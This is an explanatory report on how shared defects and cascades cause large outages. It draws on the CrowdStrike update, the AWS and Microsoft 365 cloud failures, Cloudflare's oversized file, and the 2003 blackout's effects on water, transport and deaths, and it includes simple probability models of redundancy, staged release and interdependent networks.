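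The result depends on the value of beta, and a tenth is only an illustrative assumption. Shared failures are rare, so an organisation seldom has enough of them to estimate beta from its own records. Beta also differs from one fault to another. For the CrowdStrike fault, it was 1 for two Windows servers that were both online and running an affected sensor, and 0 for a Windows server whose spare ran Linux. A company that kept duplicate Windows servers in two buildings with separate power supplies could still have lost both to the same file.

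### The monoculture dispute

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued for variety as a remedy two decades before the CrowdStrike update. Its subtitle blames "the dominance of Microsoft's products". When most computers run the same operating system, the report argues, they have the same weaknesses, and an attack that works on one will work on nearly all. The idea comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one variety of crop. The typical threat in 2003 was a worm, a program that copies itself from one vulnerable machine to the next. A worm spreads as a cascade, and it can keep spreading because the machines share a weakness.

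The US Air Force took the opposite course a few years later and planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Its chief information officer's staff asked for expert advice, and Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University held a workshop in October 2007. The resulting report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), advised the Air Force to go ahead.

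The reasoning depends on dividing attacks into classes. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a computer is set up. The workshop's experts believed these were the most common, although they had no access to data to confirm this. A monoculture helps prevent them because specialists can prepare one configuration very carefully and use it everywhere. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and a monoculture makes these worse. Trust attacks exploit the trust set up between computers, and in a network of many different systems, one weak machine is more likely to give access to the rest.

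For technology attacks, the report recommended artificial diversity. A computer can randomly rearrange a program each time it loads, for example by moving it in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack that relies on finding something at a particular location then fails on most machines. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture with this diversity is a sensible defence, and that the conventional fear of monocultures is oversimplified.

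This remedy would not have helped in July 2024, because rearranging a program does not remove its errors. Microsoft and CrowdStrike published crash records from two different machines, and the driver crashed at the same instruction on both, even though it sat at a different location in memory on each. The workshop report also notes that artificial diversity usually turns a successful intrusion into a crash. That is a good trade for preventing the theft of secrets, but it does not help keep computers running.

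Bruce Schneier co-wrote *CyberInsecurity* with six others but later found flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) points out that running two operating systems costs more and requires more expertise, and that one system run by experts is safer than two run by people with less expertise. He adds that two products provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America. He also argues that a network is about as secure as its weakest part, so each additional product can give an attacker another way in.

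These objections are stronger for attacks than for accidents. A second product helps an attacker who needs only one way in, but it also helps a hospital that needs only one working system, because unrelated products are unlikely to break in the same hour. In the calculation above, moving from one server to two independent ones cut the risk of losing the service by a factor of 100. With two products, however, something will be broken about twice as often.

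A different objection is that concentration had little to do with the outage. Weston told SecurityWeek that gradual release is the best tool for preventing outages, and that whether software runs in kernel or user mode matters much less. He said that even a user-mode program can stop a computer from starting if it deletes the wrong file. Microsoft has an interest in this view because it directs attention away from the dominance and design of Windows. Heise's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* also criticises CrowdStrike for not releasing the update in phases, but it blames the design of Windows and Falcon too, for letting a pattern file bring down the whole system.

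Some arithmetic supports Weston. If ten equal-sized companies divided CrowdStrike's customers among them, and each made a mistake like this one as often as CrowdStrike does, there would be ten times as many outages, each a tenth as large. The total number of crashed machines over the years would be the same, and gradual release would reduce it. But ten small outages probably do less harm than one large one. When a single airline is down, its passengers can find seats elsewhere, and technicians are easier to hire. Variety is therefore still useful after every company adopts careful release, mainly as protection against faults that careful release does not catch.

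### What staged release can catch

Engineers call the successive groups in a staged release "rings" and the first test a "canary", after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. A company watches each ring before widening the release or withdrawing the change. CrowdStrike says it expects this process to reveal crashes, slow performance, and sudden jumps in false alarms.

The July fault was easy to catch because it quickly crashed almost any Windows machine that received the file. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one machine in a thousand and stopped when those failed, about 8,500 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

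A fault that affects fewer machines is harder to see. If it strikes a fraction f of machines at random and the first ring has n of them, the probability that at least one machine in the ring shows the problem is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A ring of 1,000 machines has about a 63% chance of including at least one machine affected by a fault that hits one in 1,000. For a fault that hits one in 100,000, the chance is about 1%. Missing the rarer fault is tolerable because it would crash only about 85 of 8.5 million machines. But these figures assume that the ring resembles the rest of the machines. If the first ring consists of office laptops and the fault affects only hospital servers, the ring will miss the fault regardless of its size.

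The company also has to notice when an update goes wrong. A machine caught in a restart loop sends few reports or none, so the company has to treat missing reports as a warning. FirstEnergy's operators assumed that silent alarms meant nothing was wrong. Some failures also produce no symptoms. If a new pattern failed to recognise the attack it was written for, every machine in every ring would look healthy.

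Staged release also misses defects that nothing has triggered yet. CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11 in stages in early 2024. That version already contained the mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values, but it passed every stage because no pattern used the 21st field. Cloud providers have had latent defects pass through staged releases too. Staging helps against such a defect only when the trigger is itself a released change, not a date or an unusual load that reaches all machines at once.

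The main drawback of a staged release is delay. CrowdStrike sent patterns to everyone at once because customers without the latest patterns are exposed to new attacks. If each of four rings takes an hour, the last customers wait at least three hours longer than the first. An intruder who knows a new attack can use it during that time, and a company has to weigh that risk against the chance that the update itself causes damage.

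### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

CrowdStrike corrected the fault within weeks. Its sensor now supplies all 21 values, its build tools check that the number of values supplied matches the number expected, and its tests include a non-wildcard value for every field. The company also began releasing pattern files in stages, to one group of machines after another, and hired two outside firms to review its code and procedures. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that customers can now update critical machines later than test machines or keep them on a chosen version of the content. It also reports that the sensor can detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it to safe mode, which addresses crashes that withdrawing the file did not stop.

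Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) introduced quick machine recovery, which lets the company send repairs through Windows' built-in recovery system to computers that cannot start. It is on by default for Windows 11 Home. Administrators have to enable it on the Pro and Enterprise editions, which businesses use, so the computers most like those that failed in 2024 do not have this protection by default.

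The same initiative requires the security companies in Microsoft's partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. Weston acknowledged to SecurityWeek that this rule would be difficult to enforce by technical means. Microsoft relies mostly on openness about each company's practices, and can refuse to sign the drivers of a company that breaks the rule. That penalty would be severe, but Microsoft would presumably apply it only after discovering a breach, perhaps through another outage.

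The most ambitious change is to move security software out of the kernel. Independent experts told CIO Dive in March 2026 that this would be hard without weakening the software. Pavel Yosifovich, who teaches Windows architecture, said a program in user mode might learn of a malicious process too late to stop it. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, said malware running at the same level as the security product has the same chance to shut it down.

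Microsoft's *What's next* announced on 17 November 2026 that the new platform was generally available on Windows 11. It lets security products in user mode be notified of and block events involving files, processes and system settings, while Microsoft's own code does the work inside Windows. Windows has mechanisms to recover if a product causes trouble during startup. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. Its chief technology innovation officer, Alex Ionescu, said the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have, so Falcon will keep a driver in the kernel.

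## Cloud failures: dependencies nobody had counted

CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers that its customers controlled, so their technicians could repair them. Customers of a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, rent its computing and can usually do little but wait when its systems fail. They also rarely know which of those systems they depend on. AWS had a major failure in October 2025 and Microsoft had a longer one in November 2026. Each began with a latent defect, and automatic systems meant to keep the service running then spread the damage or prolonged it.

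### Zones, regions and the control plane

Cloud providers group their data centres into regions and divide a typical region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, far enough from the other zones that one fire or flood should not reach two. A shop that runs its website in three zones can lose one and keep selling.

Zones protect against failures at a single site, but not against faults in software that serves the whole region. Much of that software belongs to the control plane, which starts and directs everything else. It chooses a physical machine to host each new server, gives the server its network settings and replaces it if it breaks. A running server can often keep working while the control plane is down, but its owner cannot start another. Spreading two servers over two zones therefore removes site failures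 from the shared fraction, beta, but leaves region-wide software faults in it.

Providers also build their services on top of one another. After an outage in December 2021, AWS (2021) explained that an internal network hosted its monitoring, internal address lookups, authorisation services and parts of the control plane for rented servers. In July 2024, several AWS services, including logging and a data warehouse, had trouble for almost seven hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* traces this to one unit of a data-streaming service that AWS used internally, so customers who had never signed up for that service could still have problems with their logs.

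### The empty address record

Both of those outages were in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular region. The October 2025 failure was in the same region. It began at 23:48 Pacific time on the 19th and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes it in detail.

DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and uses to run many of its other services. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. DNS returns the numerical addresses of load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them automatically as it adds load balancers or finds broken ones.

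One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for which load balancers each name should lead to. Another, the Enactor, puts the plans into effect. AWS runs three independent Enactors in three zones, so that losing one does not stop the updates. On 19 October two of them got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
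2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that check was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted plans much older than its own. One of them was the plan that had just come back into force, and deleting it removed every address from the record.

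The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to correct the record by hand. AWS had added extra Enactors for resilience, but this race condition could occur only with at least two running.

The alarm bug in Ohio was also a race condition, but each utility ran its own copy of that program. AWS's customers in Virginia all relied on the same running address system, so one coincidence of timing cut off everyone who tried to connect.

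Customers who kept synchronised copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies, although changes were slow to pass to and from Virginia. The dependence on DynamoDB was already known. The database had failed in the same region in September 2015, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes how that failure affected other services too.

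### Twelve hours after the repair

Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the record at 02:25. The outage lasted almost twelve more hours because of what had happened inside AWS in the meantime.

A program in the control plane manages the physical machines that host customers' servers. It holds a lease on each machine, which it renews by checking the machine's state every few minutes. Those checks used DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while the database was out of reach. Servers that were already running kept working, but the control plane does not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

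When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse".

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a program handles 1,000 requests a minute, and each request expires after ten minutes. If 50,000 arrive together, the program completes 10,000 before the other 40,000 expire. New copies of those 40,000 then join the queue behind the expired ones. Unless the program can skip the expired requests, it spends the next 40 minutes on them, and by then the new copies have expired too, so it runs at full speed without completing any request in time.

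AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited the incoming work at 04:14 and restarted some of the program's machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 05:28, but a second backlog had built up in the system that sends new servers their network settings, so new servers started but had to wait for a working connection.

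That delay disrupted a third system, the automatic health checks that AWS's load balancers use to remove failing machines. The checks now failed on healthy machines because the network settings had not arrived. Machines left service, passed the next check, came back and failed again. The repeated changes overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays caused AWS's software to take capacity in whole zones out of service. Some applications no longer had enough capacity for their traffic. At 09:36 engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the connection errors caused by the missing capacity stopped.

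The sequence was a cascade because each failure left a backlog or a false signal that disabled the next system. It also reached every AWS region, where some customers of the Redshift data warehouse could not run queries for about an hour and a half because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Virginia. Even customers who had spread their work over several regions could have been affected.

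AWS's support site switched to another region as designed, but it then locked out legitimate customers because an account-information system was returning invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but had not prepared for invalid responses.

InfoQ reports that the outage renewed arguments about running in several regions or leaving public clouds. A second region would have kept many services going, but it costs more, and the two copies of the data can stop matching when the link between them slows. A second region also does not help with a dependency like Redshift's, which customers had no reason to suspect.

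### A July update and a busy morning in November

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365 began to fail at 16:20 UTC, late morning in New York. Most users could not reach email in Exchange Online, and Teams, SharePoint, the Copilot AI assistant and other services also had trouble. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives Microsoft's official duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes. *Microsoft's Outlook is back, and it brought 18 hours of mail* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Exchange traffic ran 85% below normal for nearly 18 hours, then 19% above normal as the delayed messages arrived.

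The failure was in Microsoft's network gateways, the servers that carry connections to Exchange Online and many other services. In July Microsoft had sent these gateways a Windows update that fixed an earlier problem. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update went out gradually over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months "without impact".

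The update contained a latent defect that caused lock contention. A software lock lets only one process at a time use a shared resource, while the others wait. Contention gets worse as more processes run at once, and a server with more processor cores runs more of them. If each core needs a particular lock for 1% of its working time, sixteen busy cores together need it about 16% of the time, and waits are short. Ninety-six cores need it about 96% of the time, so long queues form. Microsoft had run its load tests on older machines with fewer cores, where the defect was less likely to appear.

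According to the final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the Microsoft 365 outage happened because planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity, Teams traffic had shifted onto the gateways that Exchange Online used, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the Teams traffic had moved automatically about 15 hours earlier, and that nearly 14% of server capacity was unavailable.

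In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before. In its final report, which 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* notes is the version that now stands, Microsoft attributed it to planned maintenance. The correction matters because Microsoft could have postponed the maintenance, or finished it before the Americas woke up, if it had known how little margin was left.

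### From server to server

Microsoft's traffic system checks which gateways are responding and moves users away from any that are not. On 12 November this spread the failure, because each time a server locked up, its work moved to the others. They had the same defect, and the added work made them more likely to lock up too.

Suppose there are 100 gateway servers, each able to carry 100 units of traffic, and the normal peak is 7,000 units, or 70 per server. Taking 14 servers out raises the load on each of the rest to about 81, and another 700 units from Teams raises it to just under 90. Without the defect, nine more servers could fail before the remaining 77 reached their limit of 100. But if the defect makes any server lock up above 90, losing one more raises the load to 90.6, and all the remaining servers lock up.

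The example shows how both patterns contributed, although real servers did not all have the same threshold and some isolated failures began in the hours after Teams moved. Microsoft states that the three conditions would normally have been harmless together, so the shared defect was necessary. Rerouting turned scattered failures into a cascade, and more than 80% of the gateways stopped responding in under two hours.

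Engineers had trouble seeing this because a server that has taken over other servers' work looks much like one facing a surge of new users. It took them until about 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, to determine that total traffic had not risen and that missing servers were causing the overload.

Microsoft also had barriers between regions that should have kept the outage from spreading. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists a "failed containment system" among the causes. The preliminary report attributed that failure to "a separate issue", so the outage involved at least two faults that nobody had noticed.

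Microsoft Teams could switch between two independent gateway systems of different designs, while Office Watch reports that Exchange Online was too large to do so. Microsoft therefore had some of the variety that *CyberInsecurity* recommended, but the alternative gateway system was too small for the service that most needed it. The variety also contributed to the outage, because it let Teams move its traffic onto the gateways that Exchange Online could not leave.

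### Why Microsoft could not undo the update

Companies that release software in stages can usually undo a change quickly by reinstalling the previous version or turning off the new code with a switch called a feature flag. These methods work best when the fault appears soon after the change. When a faulty configuration set off an earlier outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud, the company blocked further changes and restored the "last known good" settings across its network, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*.

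The code that failed in November 2026 was months old. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote that because of this the normal rollback and feature flags "were unable to quickly revert the change". *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that engineers had to write a new update to return this part of Windows to its earlier behaviour. An old defect is also harder to find, because engineers looking for a cause tend to start with whatever changed that week. An early Microsoft statement, reproduced in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), did mention a recent network change.

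Restarting the servers helped only briefly, because email programs and phones kept trying to connect and the waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it returned, much as the expired leases had overwhelmed AWS's control plane. Engineers began installing the corrected code at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began. They brought servers back in batches, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe, so that enough would be working to share the backlog.

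According to Neowin's account of the final report, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), the outage also delayed the removal of malicious messages that Microsoft's security software recognises only after delivery, because the latest information on threats was unavailable. Users whose email had come back had no way to know that this protection was delayed. No business email was permanently lost, but some messages to long-inactive consumer accounts expired and bounced.

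### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a worldwide failure on 18 November 2025. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file that lists which features of a request to use. Cloudflare's systems rebuilt this file every few minutes and sent it to machines across its network.

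A change to database permissions made the query that generated the file return duplicate entries, which roughly doubled the file's size. The program that read the file had a fixed limit of 200 features, well above the usual number. The program failed because the file exceeded that limit, not because of any error in the model's output, and websites that relied on the program returned errors.

As in the CrowdStrike outage, a company sent a data file everywhere at once and a program could not handle it. But Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, and only the updated parts produced bad files. Good and bad files alternated for a while, so the network recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Making the change gradually did not protect customers, because every file the database produced went to the whole network within minutes. Cloudflare stopped producing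 new files and restored an older one, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the trouble began.

### What automatic recovery takes for granted

Removing a failed server makes sense if the remaining servers are healthier, which is usually true when failures are independent. If each of 1,000 servers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, about one will fail, and sharing out its work adds only about 0.1% to each remaining server's load. The assumption that the remaining servers were healthier was false at Microsoft because they had the same defect, and at AWS because the health checks were wrong.

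If 1,000 servers like these fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same hour is less than one in a million. Ten failures in an hour therefore probably indicate a shared cause or a bad check, and the recovery system should stop removing servers until a person has looked. AWS is applying a version of this idea by limiting how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The drawback is that when the servers really are dead, the load balancer will keep sending customers' requests to them.

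These outages don't show that providers would do better with less automation. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide after the outage, but only until it had fixed the race condition, because it relies on automation to keep so many records up to date. Automatic recovery also handles many small failures that customers never notice and that don't lead to public incident reports. The published cases are therefore a biased sample and cannot show how often automatic recovery does harm.

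A defect's long silence is also weak evidence that it is harmless. Suppose a fault appears only when a company has reduced capacity, which happens on one day in ten, and has also moved extra traffic onto the same servers, which happens on one day in twenty. If the two are independent, they coincide on one day in 200. The chance of getting through 100 days without trouble is then

(1 − 1/200)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

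The fault would probably cause no problems for more than three months, but it would almost certainly appear within a few years. Releasing the update in stages over several weeks would probably not reveal it either, since every stage could finish before the two conditions occurred together.

Better tests would catch some of these defects. Microsoft could have loaded its newest servers as heavily as its older ones, and AWS is now building tests of the lease recovery that collapsed in October. But companies cannot test every combination of conditions, since twenty conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in more than a million ways. They can also limit how far an unknown defect spreads, as Microsoft tried to do with its barriers between regions. Those barriers need testing too, most directly by overloading part of the network on purpose and checking whether the rest stays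 up.

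## How far failures travel from one sector to another

Barriers inside a provider's network limit how many of its customers lose service, but they don't protect the people who depend on the customers that do lose it. An organisation has a direct loss when something it uses itself fails, as when a hospital's computers crash. It has a knock-on loss when its own equipment works but something it needs from others stops arriving. A hospital that loses power, and then loses water because the city's pumps have no power either, has two knock-on losses in a row.

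A list of a component's users gives a fair idea of the direct losses if it fails. Knock-on losses are harder to predict because they depend on who supplies whom, what each organisation keeps in reserve and how long the failure lasts. The 2003 blackout began in the power sector, so nearly all the harm outside that sector was knock-on. The CrowdStrike update crashed computers in many sectors within the same hour, and much of the harm was direct.

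### Water, traffic and telephones in 2003

Cleveland's most serious problem was water, which the city pumps from Lake Erie. By 17:00, fifty minutes after the blackout began, four pumping stations and their backup systems had lost power. At the worst point, 1.5 million people had little or no water pressure, and millions of gallons of untreated sewage ran into the lake and the Cuyahoga River. These figures come from *Effects of Catastrophic Events on Transportation System Management and Operations* (DeBlasio, Regan and colleagues, 2004), a pair of reports for the US Department of Transportation. The loss of water pressure threatened a third service, firefighting, so the county brought in water tankers from elsewhere in Ohio.

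The Electricity Forum's *How Toronto kept the water flowing during blackout* reports that the city was days from running out of water, and that conservation, including temporarily shutting down large industrial users, eased the threat. In New York, the pumps that supply drinking water to buildings of more than six floors stopped working, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*.

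Transport stopped faster. DeBlasio and colleagues, in their New York report, count 11,600 junctions where traffic signals went dark together, and 413 subway trains that stopped with more than 400,000 passengers aboard. Near Detroit, one county road agency had 1,300 dark signals and 20 portable generators. Some failures then hampered the response to others. Cleveland's transit agency sent buses to collect passengers from stranded trains, but the buses got stuck in traffic caused by the dark signals. Half of the local motoring association's 400 emergency trucks were out of action because their in-cab computers could not receive the data directing them to stranded drivers.

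Mobile networks across the region became unreliable and then stopped, although Cleveland's transit staff could use both mobile phones and landlines throughout. The internet's largest backbones, its main long-distance links, apparently kept working, but companies could not use them without power for their own equipment. IT World Canada's *Lessons learned*, citing the monitoring firm Renesys, reports that more than 2,000 of the roughly 9,700 customer networks in the blackout area had severe outages lasting over four hours.

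### Counting the deaths

Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated how many people the 2003 blackout killed in New York City. They fitted a statistical model to the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005, adjusting for weather, season and long-term trends. During the blackout, deaths from accidents rose by an estimated 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%), for a total of about 90 extra deaths.

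The interval for accidents is wide because the blackout lasted only two days and few people die in accidents on any given day. The result for disease is more certain and more surprising. Anderson and Bell found that mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of August. It would have dipped if the blackout had only hastened deaths that were a few days away.

A blackout can kill people in more and less direct ways. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues found more emergency calls for breathing and heart problems, and more hospital visits by people whose breathing devices had failed. Less directly, an old person may have to climb many flights of stairs in a hot building because the lift and air conditioning have stopped. The estimate of 90 deaths includes all of these causes, but it can't show how many people died from each.

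*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) uses a model trained on deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died in Spain and Portugal without the April 2025 blackout. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300. Officials had confirmed seven deaths from the blackout. The paper found no clear rise in Portugal. It also found none in Spain over the whole week, possibly because some of those who died were very frail and would have died a few days later anyway.

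An earlier Spanish estimate is similar but less certain. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with an interval from −35 to 330, which includes zero. The central estimates are about 11 deaths per million people in New York and about 4 per million in Spain. That difference is plausible, since New York's blackout lasted longer and came in hot weather. But each figure comes from a single event, so neither is a reliable death rate for blackouts in general.

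### Hospitals on 19 July 2024

The best measurements of the CrowdStrike outage's effect on health care came from researchers who were already monitoring American hospitals for signs of ransomware (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*). They probed hospitals' public internet addresses every three hours and flagged a hospital when the number that responded was at least two standard deviations above or below its two-week average. They separately tested the connections that hospitals' electronic patient records use to exchange data with other programs.

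Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34%) showed a disruption immediately after the update. A threshold of two standard deviations will flag some hospitals on any day, so a few of these probably had unrelated problems. But coincidence can't explain the overall result, because the tests of record systems found 128 outages on 19 July, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks.

Four of the researchers then classified 1,098 affected services by purpose. They judged that 239 directly involved patient care, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and reading medical records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas. More than half were either irrelevant to care, like donation pages, or impossible to identify. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

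Tully and colleagues included only organisations that used patient-record software from one company, Epic, so their 34% is not an estimate for all American hospitals. Their probes could miss ward computers that crashed behind a firewall, and a system that stopped responding to outside probes might have kept working for the staff inside. They had no data on whether patients came to harm, so the study has no figure comparable to the 90 deaths in New York.

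Knock-on losses are harder to find in the records of that day, but some are clear. Several of the largest medical laboratory companies in the United States had delays or could not process results, so even a hospital with no CrowdStrike software could have to wait for a blood test. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights worldwide, disrupting the plans of passengers who had no connection to CrowdStrike. Tully and colleagues also mention trouble at emergency services in several countries. One news report they cite is about the London Ambulance Service, which took 4,500 emergency calls during the outage. It was also 31°C in London, and hot weather increases emergency calls, so the total doesn't show how many were due to the crashed computers.

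### When two networks need each other

These chains were short and ran mostly in one direction. In theory, far worse can happen when dependence runs both ways. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, used the example of power stations and the computers that control them. In their model, each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs that station. Stations also have random links to other stations, and computers to other computers. A failure then unfolds as follows:

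1. Some stations fail at random, and their computers fail with them.
2. The losses cut other stations off from the main connected group. The model treats these as failed too, so their computers stop.
3. Losing those computers cuts off still more computers, whose stations stop in turn.
4. The damage passes back and forth until a round causes no new losses.

Let p be the fraction of stations that survive the first step, k the average number of links each station or computer has within its own network, and P the fraction still working at the end. For a single large network with random links,

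P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

The bracket is the chance that a station has at least one link to the group that still works. With two such networks, a station needs a link of this kind and so does its computer, which squares the bracket:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

The square turns a gradual decline into an abrupt collapse. When k = 4, a single network that initially loses 39% of its stations still has 54% working, and some connected group survives until the initial loss reaches 75%. With two interdependent networks, an initial loss of 38% leaves 37% working, but a loss of 39% leaves essentially none. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks (2020)*, a review of this research, also describes gradual failure in isolated networks and abrupt failure in interdependent ones.

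Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few highly connected hubs, which helps a single network withstand random failures, can make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable. Most random failures in a single network miss the hubs. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub may rely on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and the hub fails when that node is cut off.

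In the model, dependence is total, failure is immediate, and nobody has a generator or repairs anything. When FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped in 2003, its power stations did not shut down, so the harm was slower and less certain than in the model. The sudden collapse in the model requires two-way dependence. If computers need power stations but the stations don't need computers, damage passes between the networks only once, and the second network shrinks gradually.

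### What incident records show

The most direct way to test such models is to compare them with real infrastructure failures. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) analysed failures in Europe up to June 2009, using a worldwide database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions that was updated daily from news reports. It found that fewer sectors caused cascades than many models assumed, and that the reports hardly ever described two sectors depending on each other.

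In *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, the same five researchers (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) found that cascades between sectors were not rare but followed a small number of one-way routes around energy and telecommunications. Most of the cascades stopped quickly. The 2003 blackout fits the one-way pattern, since power failed first and water, transport and telephones followed.

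These records suggest that infrastructures do not commonly bring each other down in a loop. They are weaker evidence that such a loop could never matter. In the model with k = 4, an initial loss of 5% ends with only about 6% of stations lost, so two networks could have years of small, short failures and still collapse after a large one. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how tightly the real networks depend on each other, which they cannot learn by counting past incidents.

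News reports also give a misleading view of how failures spread. They cover a power cut that darkens a town but not a factory that lost a supplier for a day and kept running on its stock, so cascades look more common among failures than they are. Reporters may also stop following a cascade after one or two steps, which makes cascades look shorter than they are. They will notice that a laboratory has closed, but perhaps not that a clinic across town postponed an operation because its test results were late.

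Another problem is that the 2010 analysis ends before most organisations had moved much of their work to a few cloud providers, so it provides little evidence about failures that start there. The AWS outage in October 2025 was serious because it affected so many customers at the first step. Such a database might record an outage like that as a familiar one-way cascade from provider to customers that ended after a few steps, and a count of steps would not show how many customers it affected.

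Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure. That follows if the case depends on unknown links among all sectors. But if most cascades start in two sectors, the same findings give regulators a reason to demand more of those two.

### Reserves, and how long they last

When one sector fails, the sectors that depend on it can usually keep working for a while on some reserve, such as a generator, a stock of supplies or staff who can do the job by hand. Each reserve shortens the outage that reaches the next organisation.

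For example, a power cut lasts 30 hours, a waterworks can supply its customers from storage for 12, and a hospital has its own tank that lasts 24. The taps run dry for 18 hours, but the hospital never runs out. If the power cut lasts only 10 hours, nobody loses water. If it lasts 72, the city is without water for 60 hours and the hospital for 36. In general, if the first failure lasts D hours and the reserves along the chain last B₁, B₂ and so on, the outage after n steps lasts

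D − (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ) hours,

or does not happen if the result is zero or less. This may be why most cascades in the records stop quickly. It also means that repairing the first failure sooner protects every later organisation in the chain, including those that nobody knew were in it.

The formula leaves out the time each service needs to restart, which lengthens the outage further. Power returned to the Cleveland transit agency's rail yard at 04:10 on 15 August, but its light rail system was not powered until 12:20. Users can also make a stock last longer by cutting consumption, as Toronto's did. If they halve their consumption, the water lasts twice as long.

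Many reserves are only large enough for local failures. Rain flooded several sunken freeways in Detroit after the blackout because the drainage pumps had no power. DeBlasio and colleagues report that the contractors who would normally have supplied generators for the pumps had already sent them elsewhere. If a firm has 10 generators and 100 customers, and each customer needs one on 1% of days, independently of the others, the chance that more than 10 will need one on the same day is less than one in 100 million. But when the whole region loses power, all 100 customers need a generator at once, and at least 90 of them won't get one.

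Manual work has similar limits. The truck ferry between Detroit and Windsor, which carries about eight large trucks at a time, lost its electronic reservation system but processed its freight documents by hand and still had room for more vehicles. Police officers can direct traffic when signals fail, but they could cover only a few of the junctions around Detroit that lost their signals. Tully and colleagues note that hospital staff are often poorly prepared for the procedures they use when computers fail, and earlier research has linked those procedures to more medical errors.

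Reserves can also fail from the same cause as the system they back up. Four separate power feeds serve the road tunnel between Detroit and Windsor, and on 14 August all four lost power for the first time. The fans and lights stopped, and the operator closed the tunnel. The George Washington Bridge in New York also drew power from several places, but one of them was outside the blackout, so the bridge kept its electricity. The tunnel's extra feeds added nothing to B in the formula, although they would have helped if a single cable had failed.

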